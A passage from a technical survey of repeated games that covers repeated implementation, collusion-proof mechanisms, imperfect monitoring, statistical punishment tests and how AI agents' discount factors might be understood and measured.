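- If two or more agents announce positive numbers, the one with the highest number chooses the outcome in every later round. A tie goes to the agent listed first.

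The schedule for a lone objector lets it choose the outcome in some rounds and gives it an outcome it dislikes in the others. Agent 1 in the example has a target of 2. It averages 3.5 when it chooses, because it takes a, and gets 0 from outcome b. The rounds in which it chooses must therefore make up 2/3.5, or 4/7, of the total discounted weight. When δ = 1/2, the rounds have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and agent 1 gets exactly 4/7 by choosing in rounds 1, 4, 7 and every third round after that.

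The agents can no longer collude on b, because agent 1 would announce a positive number and average 2 instead of 0 from the next round on. By the same reasoning, every agent in every equilibrium expects at least its target from round 2 on. If it expected less, it could have announced a positive number one round earlier without affecting that round's outcome.

We still need to show that no agent gets more than its target. Suppose some agent announced a positive number in equilibrium. As long as at least two agents disagree about the best outcome in some state, some agent would get less than it could by choosing every outcome itself, so it would do better to outbid the others. All agents therefore announce zero in equilibrium, and every outcome is one that f uses. If f is efficient among those outcomes, one agent can exceed its target only if another falls short, which no agent would accept.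 So each agent gets exactly its target.

The regime raises the payoffs that agents can guarantee themselves until those payoffs together lie on the efficient frontier. This leaves only one feasible and individually rational payoff profile, and it is efficient, so the folk theorem no longer yields any inefficient equilibria.

Reporting honestly and announcing zero is an equilibrium, but the incentive for it is weak. One agent's false report changes nothing when the others agree, and an agent that announces a positive number gets the same payoff as it would from honesty. Lee and Sabourian note that the designer can make honesty strictly better by giving a lone objector slightly less than its target payoff, but the regime then guarantees the target payoffs only approximately.

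### What the positive result requires

A function is efficient in the range if no mix of the outcomes it uses would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Lee and Sabourian prove that, with three or more agents and δ above 1/2, a designer can guarantee the target payoffs of any such function from round 2 on. The result requires each agent to have some fixed outcome that gives it no more than its target payoff on average, along with minor conditions that exclude special cases. If no other way of assigning these outcomes to states gives the same payoffs, the designer can also guarantee the function's outcomes from round 2 on.

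Round 1 is an exception because no agent could have objected in an earlier round, so the agents can all lie in round 1 and be honest afterwards. One remedy is to have them announce numbers before the first state is known. With only two agents, the designer also can't tell who is lying when their reports differ, so it needs an outcome for each possible disagreement that rewards neither agent for lying.

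The requirement that δ exceed 1/2 comes from the schedule for a lone objector, not from deterrence. If δ = 0.4, the first round has weight 0.6 and all later rounds together have 0.4, so the total weight on agent 1's own choices can be at least 0.6 or at most 0.4, but not 4/7 (about 0.57). If the designer can use payments to give an objector exactly its target in every round, the designer needs no such schedule, and the result holds for any δ.

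### Short horizons and impatient agents

The relevant condition is Maskin monotonicity when agents meet once, and efficiency when patient agents meet endlessly. Mezzetti and Renou connect these seemingly unrelated conditions through dynamic monotonicity, which applies to finite and infinite horizons and to any discount factor.

They consider every possible deception, meaning a plan that tells the agents which state to pretend in each round, given the true states so far. If a deception ever leads to a wrong outcome, there must be some round in which the designer can make an agent i a suitable offer. The offer consists of an outcome x now and an average payoff z afterwards. If the agents pretend θ when the state is φ, it has to satisfy

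(1 − δ)uᵢ(f(θ), θ) + δV ≥ (1 − δ)uᵢ(x, θ) + δz,

(1 − δ)uᵢ(f(θ), φ) + δW < (1 − δ)uᵢ(x, φ) + δz.

Here V is agent i's target payoff, and W is its average later payoff if the deception continues. The first condition ensures that the agent rejects the offer when the others are honest, and the second ensures that it accepts when they are lying. With a finite horizon, a smaller weight replaces δ and falls to zero in the last round. With only one round, the future terms disappear, leaving Maskin monotonicity.

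Mezzetti and Renou prove that dynamic monotonicity is necessary for repeated implementation and almost sufficient. With at least three agents, dynamic monotonicity and the no-veto-power condition are together sufficient, and the right outcomes occur from round 1 onward.

The team example shows how the condition depends on patience. The employer can reward an agent for contradicting its partner if it also sends that agent alone to the task the partner named. Doing this task lowers the agent's payoff by 3 if the partner was honest and by nothing if the partner lied. The reward can therefore be worth up to 3(1 − δ) on average before agents start to accuse honest partners. Lying together is worth 1 on average, so a large enough reward exists only if 3(1 − δ) > 1, which means δ below 2/3. Repeating the one-round rules gives a threshold of only 1/2, but no regime can raise it above 2/3. A false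 accuser takes its loss in a single round, which counts for less as δ rises, while the value of continued collusion stays the same.

The employer's task is much easier if the agents know which round is last. Honesty is the only equilibrium of the one-round mechanism and gives each agent its minmax payoff, so repeating the mechanism works for any finite number of rounds and any δ. A known last round prevents collusion here, just as it prevents cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This protection is presumably fragile, since a small doubt about the other agent's payoffs could let the agents collude on the lie again.

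### How an early objection prevents a later lie

With a few extra rounds, a designer can also guarantee some outcomes that no designer could guarantee in a single round. In Mezzetti and Renou's example, a seller offers a buyer one good in each of two rounds. Each good is worth 10 or 14 to the buyer, with equal probability. Both agents see the good's value, and the designer wants them to trade at that price.

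This goal is not Maskin monotonic. Suppose the agents treat a good worth 14 as if it were worth 10. The buyer benefits, and the seller cares only about the price, so the seller's preferences are the same whether the good is worth 10 or 14. Any alternative that would give one of them a reason to expose the lie would also give that agent a reason to object to an honest trade at 10.

With two rounds, the designer can let the seller object to the second trade before it happens. In round 2, both agents report the value and trade at that price if their reports match. If the reports differ, there is no trade. Both reporting 10 for a good worth 14 is then an equilibrium, because the seller would get nothing by contradicting the buyer. But the seller can object in round 1, and the designer then fixes the second price at 11. The table gives the seller's payoff when the first good sells for 10:

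| What the seller expects in round 2 | If it doesn't object | If it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 10 + 12δ | 10 + 11δ |
| Both always report 10 | 10 + 10δ | 10 + 11δ |

The seller objects only if it expects a lie. Other parts of the mechanism deal with lies about the first good. They rely on the buyer being risk-averse, so that a loss of 4 hurts it more than a gain of 4 helps. The designer can adjust the mechanism to any positive δ, however small. Mezzetti and Renou also show that a function that is dynamically monotonic over some finite number of rounds remains so when the designer adds another round.

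### Testing the condition

Dynamic monotonicity is hard to check directly because an endless interaction allows infinitely many deceptions. For infinite horizons, *Repeated Implementation* (Āzacis and Vida, 2019) reduces the problem to two steps. The designer first checks whether it can break up every deception in which agents lie for one round and then report honestly. It then constructs a repeated game in which the agents can coordinate on any report or act as whistle-blowers, and computes the equilibrium payoffs numerically. The function is dynamically monotonic exactly when it passes the check on one-round lies and the target payoffs are the only efficient equilibrium payoffs of this game.

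In their main example, two agents average 12 each if they are honest and 14 each if they always pretend the opposite state. The designer offers a whistle-blower a specific outcome now and an average of 13 afterwards. This outcome gives agent 1 only 10 if its partner was honest, so agent 1 declines the offer as long as 10(1 − δ) + 13δ ≤ 12, or δ ≤ 2/3. During the deception, agent 1 sometimes has to accept a round that pays 10, in which the whistle-blower's outcome would pay 11. It speaks up in such a round if

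11(1 − δ) + 13δ > 10(1 − δ) + 14δ, or δ < 1/2.

A better-chosen offer raises this limit to 3/5. The agents can both gain by lying, so Lee and Sabourian's impossibility theorem implies that the designer must fail at some level of patience, and the calculation gives that level.

Āzacis and Vida also show that dynamic monotonicity is sufficient on its own, not just necessary and almost sufficient, if the designer can use random mechanisms and there are at least three agents, who are never indifferent between two outcomes. For functions that are efficient in the range, the only condition left to check is then the one on one-round lies.

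This last result covers many designers who want to maximize a weighted sum of the agents' payoffs. In a single meeting, such designers usually need money to make honesty worthwhile. With repetition, they can use promises about later rounds instead. Suppose agents choose a level of air quality, and in the reported state an extra 0.1 would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to some agent. The designer can offer this agent the extra 0.1 in return for a reduction of 0.2 in its later payoffs. The agent refuses if the report was honest, but accepts if clean air is worth much more to it than reported, and accepting reveals that the report was false.

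### How patient do agents have to be for implementation?

The role of the discount factor differs from result to result:

| Result | Horizon | Discount factor | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Sabourian, negative | Infinite | Close enough to 1 | No regime works if every agent could gain from a lie |
| Lee and Sabourian, positive | Infinite | Above 1/2, or any δ with suitable payments | Functions that are efficient in the range work from round 2 |
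| Mezzetti and Renou | Finite or infinite | Any | Dynamic monotonicity is necessary and almost sufficient |
| Āzacis and Vida | Infinite | Any | Dynamic monotonicity is sufficient with three or more agents and random mechanisms |

Only the negative result here requires δ close to 1, so repeated implementation in general does not. Patient agents pose little problem for a designer whose goal is efficient for them. But a designer whose goal makes all the agents worse off, like the employer in the team example, should prefer impatient agents or a fixed end date.

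### What the designer has to know and control

All these results assume that every agent sees the true state in each round. The regimes need this assumption to identify a lone dissenter by comparing agents' reports, and a whistle-blower must see the state to know that the others are lying. If each agent's information is private, the designer needs other methods. Lee and Sabourian show that even if the designer occasionally sees the state, patient agents still collude when every agent gains from a lie and the chance of discovery is small enough.

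The designer doesn't observe the state, but it knows each agent's payoff from each outcome in each state, the probability of each state, and the agents' shared discount factor, δ. It needs these numbers to calculate the target payoffs and the schedule for a lone objector. Suppose it builds agent 1's schedule for δ = 1/2, with agent 1 choosing in every third round. If δ is really 0.9, the schedule gives agent 1 only about 1.29 instead of 2, so some collusion at its expense becomes possible again. If δ is really 0.4, the schedule gives it about 2.24. Agent 1 would then object even when everyone was honest, so honest reporting would no longer be an equilibrium.

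The designer must also be able to commit to the regime forever. After two agents announce positive numbers, it has to let one of them choose every later outcome, even though it would rather start again. Lee and Sabourian point out that these outcomes can often be efficient, so that the agents have no shared interest in renegotiating them. But the designer would still want to renegotiate, and if the agents expect it to give in, announcing a positive number no longer has the consequences that the proof requires.

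### The integer game

Critics of implementation theory object to the integer game, the part of these regimes in which agents try to outbid one another with whole numbers. It removes bad equilibria only because there is no highest number, so an agent can always outbid the others and no combination of positive numbers is stable. This is a peculiar way to rule out an outcome, because it describes what agents won't settle on but not what they would do.

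The objection matters in practice for computer programs, whose messages have a maximum length. Suppose the three agents in the example can't announce a number above one million. If all three announce one million, agent 1 wins the tie and chooses a in every later round. Neither of the others can change this by announcing a different number, so agent 1's permanent control is an equilibrium. Agents 2 and 3 then average 1.5 and 2, instead of the 3 that the designer wanted for each.

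Āzacis and Vida describe a version in which agents announce numbers between 0 and 1, and whoever announces the highest number below 1 takes control with that probability. This removes the need for unlimited numbers, but 0.99 loses to 0.999, so there is still no best choice. A more common fix is to add up the numbers, divide by the number of agents, and use the remainder to pick the winner. Any loser could then have won by announcing a different number, so no combination of fixed choices is stable. But agents can still randomize, and Matthew Jackson showed that when they meet only once, the resulting equilibria can be better for all of them than the outcome the designer wants.

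Lee and Sabourian (2015), in *Complexity and repeated implementation*, answer the objection with regimes that use only simple, finite mechanisms. In the two-agent version, which comes from their earlier paper, each agent reports a state and then announces 0, 1 or 2. If only one agent announces a positive number, that agent again secures its target. If both do, each gets less than its target from then on, by an amount that depends on the numbers. The agents can still randomize between 1 and 2 in equilibrium, but only in round 1. If they did so in a later round, one of them would have done better to secure its target a round earlier. When the agents are patient enough, such an equilibrium is worse for both than honest play.

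Agents who can choose among equilibria would presumably avoid this one, but a designer who relies on that loses the guarantee that full implementation was meant to provide.

Lee and Sabourian therefore add a slight preference for simple strategies. The designer varies the consequences of a pair of 2s from round to round, so agents who randomize would have to adjust their probabilities each time. An agent could instead always announce 1 in the same situation. This is simpler and gives at least the same payoff, since 1 is as good as 2 against a partner who randomizes, and it secures the target against a partner who announces 0. With this preference, and if threats must be credible, both agents announce 0 in every remaining equilibrium. The assumption is fairly weak, because simplicity matters only between strategies that give the same payoff after every history.

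## What if deviations cannot be seen with certainty?

The punishments described so far begin when agents see a deviation, so they assume perfect monitoring, which means that every agent observes every past action exactly. Often agents see only signals that depend partly on chance. A firm may see the market price but not how much its rivals produced, and a program that gets no reply can't tell whether its partner ignored the message or the network lost it. Monitoring is public if all agents see the same signal, and private if each agent sees its own.

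### False alarms under grim trigger

Suppose both agents in the running example play grim trigger and always notice a real defection. In each round of cooperation, however, there is also a 5% chance of a false alarm, after which both defect forever. Their average payoff V then satisfies

V = (1 − δ) × 3 + δ(0.95V + 0.05 × 1), so V = 1 + 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 0.95δ).

The average payoff is about 2.38 when δ = 0.9 but only about 1.34 when δ = 0.99. Without noise, it would be 3 in both cases. The first false alarm comes after 20 rounds on average. Rounds after the twentieth carry only 12% of the total weight when δ = 0.9, but 82% when δ = 0.99, so more patient agents give more weight to the long punishment. As δ approaches 1, the average payoff falls toward 1, which is what the agents would get if they never cooperated.

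Noise has little effect on whether the agents are willing to cooperate. The minimum discount factor for grim trigger rises only from 0.5 to about 0.53. Agents with δ = 0.99 are easily patient enough for the threat of punishment to deter them, but they still lose most of the benefit of cooperating.

### Milder punishments

The simplest remedy is to end the punishment after a few rounds. If both agents defect for two rounds after an alarm and then cooperate again, they average about 2.8 at either discount factor. The agents must be slightly more patient for this shorter threat to work, with a threshold discount factor of 0.67 instead of 0.62.

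A punishment can also shift payoff from one agent to the other instead of destroying it, as Farrell and Maskin's penance does. A round in which the accused cooperates while the other defects costs the agents only 1 in total, compared with 4 for a round of mutual defection. The table compares the three responses, assuming that a false alarm is equally likely to accuse either agent:

| Response to an alarm | Average payoff, δ = 0.9 | Average payoff, δ = 0.99 |
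|---|---|---|
| Both defect forever | 2.38 | 1.34 |
| Both defect for two rounds | 2.84 | 2.82 |
| The accused does one round of penance | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Penance works only if the agents know whom to accuse. Suppose instead that they see a public signal that is either good or bad. The signal is bad with probability 0.05 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one defects, whichever agent it is. Let L be the amount by which both agents' average later payoff falls after a bad signal. An agent that defects gains 2 now and raises the probability of this loss by 0.45, so the threat deters it when

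2(1 − δ) ≤ 0.45δL.

The agents also suffer the loss after 5% of the rounds in which both cooperate, which reduces their average payoff to 3 − 0.05 × δL/(1 − δ). Since δL/(1 − δ) must be at least 2/0.45, or about 4.44, their average payoff is at most 2.78.

This limit does not depend on the discount factor. More patient agents can use a smaller L, for example by flipping a weighted public coin after a bad signal to determine whether permanent defection starts. A probability of about 28% is enough when δ = 0.9, and 2.5% when δ = 0.99. This protects patient agents from the collapse under grim trigger, but they still average only 2.78.

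Cavounidis and colleagues discuss a similar Prisoner's Dilemma with two signals, where payoffs stay below the efficient level however patient the agents are. If the agents sometimes defect at random, the best equal payoff for patient agents rises slightly, from 1 to about 1.04. Random defection helps because a bad signal is unlikely if only one agent defects but very likely if both do, so an agent that expects its partner to sometimes defect faces a higher chance of a bad signal when it defects itself.

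### Signals that identify the deviator

With better signals, patient agents can come as close to efficiency as they like. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) proved that any feasible and individually rational payoffs can arise in equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1 and the public signals satisfy an identifiability condition. This condition requires that, for any two agents, there is some combination of actions at which no deviation by one produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other. As with perfect monitoring, the set of payoffs must also have full dimension. In these equilibria, agents base their actions on past public signals and none gains by deviating after any sequence of them, which is the public counterpart of subgame perfection.

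The example with good and bad signals fails the condition because a bad signal is equally likely whichever agent defects. It would still fail if the two defections had different effects. For example, if Column's defection raised the probability of a bad signal only to 0.3, Row could produce the same probability by defecting five times out of nine. When each agent has two actions, a third possible signal is typically enough to tell their deviations apart.

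Identifiability removes the waste by letting the agents transfer later payoff between themselves. To deter a defection in the example, a bad signal must lower an agent's average later payoff by 0.49 when δ = 0.9, but by only 0.045 when δ = 0.99. If the signals distinguish Row's deviations from Column's, the agents can raise one's average later payoff by almost exactly as much as they lower the other's. False alarms still occur, but they move payoff back and forth between the agents, and the loss disappears as δ approaches 1.

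Agents may not know how signals depend on actions. *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) gives identifiability conditions under which a folk theorem still holds. *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games* (Sugaya and Yamamoto, 2020) proves a folk theorem for agents who learn an unknown state from private signals.

### Private signals and review phases

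When signals are private, agents may also disagree about whether a punishment should begin. Suppose both agents are meant to cooperate and Row gets a bad signal about Column. In equilibrium, Row knows that Column cooperated, so Row concludes that the signal is false. Column probably saw nothing unusual and would mistake a punishment for a new defection. Row would therefore rather ignore the signal, but if Row always ignores bad signals, Column can defect without being punished.

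Even so, *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) showed that the folk theorem holds for almost all two-agent games of this kind if each agent's signal can take enough values. The agents need neither messages nor a public coin. According to *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), Sugaya's agents judge each other over long review phases and coordinate punishments by communicating through their actions.

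If agents can exchange free messages, as programs usually can, the signals can be cruder. An earlier paper, *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012), requires only that the signals distinguish each agent's actions from one another. It covers payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium, as Friedman's theorem does.

In a review phase, agents collect evidence over many rounds before deciding whether to punish. Suppose an agent's record shows a defection in 5% of the rounds in which it cooperates and in 50% of the rounds in which it defects. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always cooperates will have 5 recorded defections on average, and one that always defects will have 50. If 15 or more recorded defections trigger a punishment, the cooperator fails about one review in 7,000, while the defector practically always fails.

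But an agent that defects in ten of the 100 rounds expects only 9.5 bad entries and will usually pass. An agent with a clean record near the end can also defect safely, and one that has already failed has no reason to keep cooperating. Longer reviews reduce false alarms but delay the punishment, so agents must be more patient.

### Test-then-Punish

Capitaine and colleagues argue that most of the theory of imperfect monitoring proves that equilibria exist without giving agents a procedure to follow. They propose a procedure based on statistical tests, for agents who have agreed to randomize. Suppose two programs share a communication channel and agree that each will transmit with probability 1/2 in every round. Each program observes whether the other transmitted, but not the probability it used. A single transmission is consistent with the agreement, but a long run of them is evidence that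 the program is transmitting more often than it agreed to.

For each agent, the others test the null hypothesis that it uses the agreed probabilities in every round. All agents see the same actions and apply the same test, so they reach the same result at the same time. As soon as any test rejects the hypothesis, everyone switches permanently to a stage-game equilibrium. Because this punishment is a stage-game equilibrium, the results, like Friedman's theorem, don't cover all payoffs above the minmax.

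The first version uses an anytime-valid test, which agents can check after every round without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each round multiplies the score by

(estimated probability of the action taken) / (agreed probability of that action).

The estimated probability of an action is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent took it, plus 1, divided by the number of earlier rounds plus the number of available actions. For example, if the program transmits in the first round, the estimated probability that it transmits in the second is 2/3. Transmitting again then multiplies the score by 4/3, and staying silent multiplies it by 2/3. If the program does transmit half the time, these multipliers average 1, so the score does not tend to grow.

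By Ville's inequality, the probability that an honest agent's score ever reaches a given level is at most 1 divided by that level. With two agents and a punishment level of 40, the chance that an honest agent is ever punished is at most 2/40, or 5%, even in an infinite game. A program that transmits in every round has a score of 2ᵗ/(t + 1) after t rounds, which passes 40 in round 9.

Smaller deviations take longer to detect, so deterring them requires more patient agents. If detection takes τ rounds, the condition on δ in the perfect-monitoring theorem becomes a condition on δ^τ, with a small correction for false alarms. For example, if grim trigger needs δ of at least 0.5 under perfect monitoring, a detection time of 25 rounds raises that minimum to about 0.97.

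Capitaine and colleagues prove a finite bound on the expected detection time only for stationary deviations, in which an agent uses different probabilities for the whole game. An agent could instead behave honestly for 1,000 rounds and then cheat, which would barely change its overall frequencies for some time. The anytime version therefore gives only an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a little from a stationary deviation.

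The second version divides the game into batches of equal length. After each batch, the agents compare how often each action occurred in it with the agreed probabilities, and they punish if the difference is too large. Each test ignores earlier batches, so an agent cannot use past compliance to offset a later deviation. An agent can vary its behaviour within a batch, but it passes the test only if its frequencies stay close to the agreed ones, which limits its gain. It can still take its most profitable actions early in the batch, although this gains it little if δ is high.

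| | Anytime version | Batch version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | All rounds so far | The current batch |
| Deviations deterred | Stationary ones | All |
| Type of equilibrium | Approximate Nash | Approximate subgame-perfect, except after a small share of unlikely histories |
| Wrongful punishment | Probability below a chosen limit | Certain to happen eventually |

Wrongful punishment is certain to happen eventually in the batch version, because every batch carries some risk of a false alarm and the game has infinitely many batches. Patient agents can still get close to their target payoffs because the first false alarm comes so late that discounting makes it almost irrelevant. For a given batch length, the result therefore sets an upper limit on δ as well as a lower one. Agents with δ above the upper limit need longer batches to make false alarms rarer.

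The guarantees also require extremely long relationships. For two agents with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, an approximation error of 0.1 requires batches of about 1.1 million rounds. At the corresponding values of δ, the relationship lasts roughly 180 to 360 million rounds on average. A pair of fast programs might complete that many rounds, but few firms or governments could. These numbers come from conservative bounds in the proof, so much shorter batches may work in practice.

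### Large populations

When many agents interact, a single agent's deviation may hardly affect what the others see. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure this effect with differential privacy, a concept that computer scientists developed to protect individuals in databases. Signals are (ε, γ)-differentially private if, whenever one agent changes its action, the probability P(E) of any set of signals E stays within the limits

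e^(−ε)P(E) − γ and e^(ε)P(E) + γ.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a deviation can then lower an agent's expected later payoff by at most ε + γ. That loss has weight δ, and the immediate gain has weight 1 − δ. In equilibrium, therefore, no agent can have an opportunity to gain more in a single round than

η = (ε + γ) × δ/(1 − δ).

When η is small, the agents must play something close to a stage-game equilibrium in every round. With private signals, this may be a correlated equilibrium, in which the agents base their choices on related private information.

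Suppose an inspector publishes the actions of 10 agents chosen at random from 10,000 in each round, and the agents learn nothing else about one another. Then ε = 0 and γ = 0.001. If defecting gains 0.4, the same share of the payoff range as in the running example, cooperation requires 0.001 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.4. So δ must be at least 0.9975, which means the relationship must last about 400 rounds on average. With 100,000 agents and the same 10 inspections, it must last about 4,000 rounds. An inspector could prevent this increase by checking a fixed share of agents rather than a fixed number.

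Pai and colleagues find the same effect when agents see only noisy totals, such as the price in a market with many firms. For any fixed noise level and δ, η falls to zero as the population grows, so large groups of firms can't collude. The theorem also rules out equilibria that are much worse than any stage-game equilibrium, like the one that can trap patient agents in the game with actions X and Y.

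Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a sharper bound by averaging incentives over the whole game instead of examining each history separately. They measure the detectability of a deviation by the average squared proportional change in signal probabilities. In any equilibrium,

gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the agent's payoff).

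Incentives therefore depend on how detectability compares with 1 − δ. If detectability falls by a factor of 100, the relationship must last about 100 times longer to provide the same incentives.

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. If each agent's action produces an accurate signal only 55% of the time, agents with δ = 0.9 can't sustain any mutual cooperation. With δ = 0.99, the bound allows an average payoff of up to 0.95. The bound holds even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and privately tells each agent what to do. A platform with weak signals therefore has to improve them or make the relationship last longer, because controlling who sees them can't get around the bound.

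### When learners explore

Learning programs create a similar problem even when everyone sees every action. A program can't learn what an action earns without trying it, so many programs choose at random in a small share of rounds. Suppose two programs in the running example each do this in 10% of rounds, picking each action with equal probability. Each then defects in 5% of the rounds in which it would otherwise cooperate, and at least one of them defects this way in almost 10% of rounds.

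If both programs follow grim trigger except when they explore, cooperation lasts only about ten rounds on average. Including the payoffs from exploration, each program averages about 2.11 when δ = 0.9 and 1.32 when δ = 0.99. Better monitoring of actions would not help, because these defections really happened and lowered the partner's payoff by 3 each time. The partner can't tell whether a defection was an experiment or an attempt to exploit it.

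Test-then-Punish suggests a way to handle exploration. The programs can treat it as part of the agreed behaviour, so that each may defect 5% of the time, and then test whether either defects more often. Programs usually explore less as they learn, so the agreed rate would have to change during training, but Capitaine and colleagues' tests assume fixed probabilities. A program could also use its allowance for deliberate defections. A designer who controls both programs can prevent this by using a public random device to choose the rounds in which each explores, so each can check whether the other's defection was scheduled.

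Excusing exploration has a drawback, because a program that learns only from its own rewards has to experience a punishment before it can learn to avoid one. This applies to Q-learning, a common method of learning the value of actions by trial and error. If its partner excuses every exploratory defection, the program learns that defecting earns 5 instead of 3 and does not reduce its later rewards.

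## What is an AI agent's discount factor, and what if nobody knows it?

The thresholds so far treat δ as one number that everyone knows. For an AI agent, at least four quantities can pass for its discount factor:

| Quantity | What sets it | When it matters for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another round | The situation | If the agent believes in it and acts on it |
| Training discount, γ | The programmer | Through the behaviour that training produced |
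| Patience in choices about money | Training data and the prompt, for a language model | If the same patience governs play |
| Memory and episode length | The program's design and its training schedule | They limit which consequences can reach the agent |

The δ in grim trigger's condition, δ ≥ 1/2, is the weight the agent gives to the next round when it chooses. For an agent that calculates expected payoffs, this weight is its patience multiplied by its estimate of the chance of another round.

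### What the agent believes about the next round

The true length of a game can't influence an agent that doesn't know it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its earlier version on this point. Language models played the running example for between 7 and 15 rounds, and the earlier version compared their cooperation with the prediction for a game with a known last round, which is permanent defection. But the prompts never mentioned a last round, and models that expect the game to continue for long enough can cooperate in equilibrium. The corrected version therefore reports the cooperation rates, 0.89 to 0.95, only as a finding about behaviour.

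Experimenters can avoid this problem by stating the chance of another round in the prompt, as *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) did in some of its sessions. Even then, agents may not respond to that number as the theory predicts. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), when the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini always defected and OpenAI's model always cooperated.

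### Training discounts and episodes

In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ is a parameter of the return, the discounted sum of rewards that an agent is trained to maximize. Garrido-Merchán shows how γ affects what a program learns when it plays against tit-for-tat. With γ = 0.6, below tit-for-tat's threshold of 2/3, the best policy is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, while with γ = 0.8 it is to cooperate every round.

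After training, the program follows the policy it has learned and no longer uses γ. Suppose an engineer trains a program with γ = 0.6 and then puts it into games that continue with probability 0.95. It keeps alternating and averages about 2.56, although it could earn 3 by cooperating.

The discount factor in the configuration file can also differ from the one the program effectively learns with. If γ = 0.99 but training games continue after each round with probability only 0.4, the program learns as if δ were 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.4. It will learn to defect against grim trigger, even though its programmer may consider it extremely patient.

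Many training setups use episodes of fixed length and count only the rewards within an episode. In a ten-round episode against grim trigger, without discounting, a program that can see the round number does best by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round, which earns 32 instead of 30. A program that sees only the previous round's actions can't identify the last round, so its best policy is to cooperate throughout. A shorter memory can therefore protect cooperation, although a program with no memory can't punish defection.

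### How patient are language models?

Psychologists measure patience by offering people a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) applies a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices to language models. The answers yield a discount rate k, where a payment D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of the same payment today. The rate was 0.0025 for the small open model Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.013 for a human control group. A payment 30 days away is therefore worth 72% of its face value at the human rate and 95% at a rate of 0.0016.

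To use such a rate in a repeated game, we have to convert days into rounds. Even the human rate gives the next round a weight of about 0.99 if rounds are a day apart, and 0.92 if they are a week apart. Programs often interact many times a day, so discounting at this rate would hardly lower their δ, which would then depend almost entirely on the chance of another round.

But the questionnaire results may not reflect stable preferences. In a finer test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised the later payment to as much as 20 times the immediate one to find where a model switched to the later payment. Qwen3-4B switched in 26 of the 27 questions, but at an average k of 0.076, about 30 times the figure from the questionnaire. When it reasoned step by step first, it switched in only 10. In one of the 17 questions where it never switched, it preferred $31 today to a guaranteed $620 in a week, which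 implies a weight below 0.05 on a payment a week away. An agent with that weight could not sustain cooperation in a game with weekly rounds.

The order in which a prompt lists the options can affect a model's choice more than the delay does. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the larger sum when it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. Order affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less: it chose the larger sum 96% and 92% of the time, respectively. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices did not vary with delay and reward the way discounting predicts.

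Even a consistent model may not have a single δ. *Utility Engineering* (2025) left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve, and found that GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic one, like the formula with k above. With k = 1 per round, the current round and the next two have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The next round counts half as much as this one, but the round after that counts two-thirds as much as the next. The folk theorems assume that the ratio between consecutive rounds is always the same. An agent whose ratio changes in this way may plan to cooperate in a later round and then change its mind when that round arrives.

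It is also unclear whose patience the answers express. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model asked to explain its choice said that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a discount rate common in human experiments. That explanation may be inaccurate, but imitation of people is a plausible source of the answers. A model may also try to apply its user's patience. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much compensation a user should get for a 60-minute delay, changing only the user's country. The models consistently recommended the most for users in Europe and usually the least for users in Africa. Two copies of one model might therefore behave as if they had different discount factors when they act for different users.

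An AI agent's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it plays. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' answers to standard questionnaires about social and environmental preferences with their choices in games of one to five rounds. The models' answers gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, but their choices in the games gave it almost none. The questionnaires did not cover patience, but this gap is a reason to doubt that a model's stated patience would match its behavior in a game.

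It is hard to measure δ from play because different causes can produce the same choice. An agent may contribute little to a common project because it discounts the benefits, because it looks only one round ahead, or because it doesn't care about its partner. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate a discount factor together with the probability that the agent looks only one round ahead, so they don't have to attribute every short-sighted choice to impatience.

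A designer with access to a model's internals might set its patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed vector to Qwen3-4B-Instruct's activations and raised the odds of long-term over short-term answers by a factor of about 3.4. They call this evidence suggestive, and they did not test it in repeated games.

### When many agents run on one model

A company may run thousands of copies of the same model, each handling one conversation and then stopping. Considered alone, each copy has no next round, so its δ is 0. But the company that provides the model may operate in the same market for years.

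*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the providers as the players. Each provider advises a known share of a large population of clients, who may be people or programs. Clients meet at random to play a game, and each follows its provider's recommendation without knowing who advises the other side. Each provider wants to maximize its own clients' total payoff.

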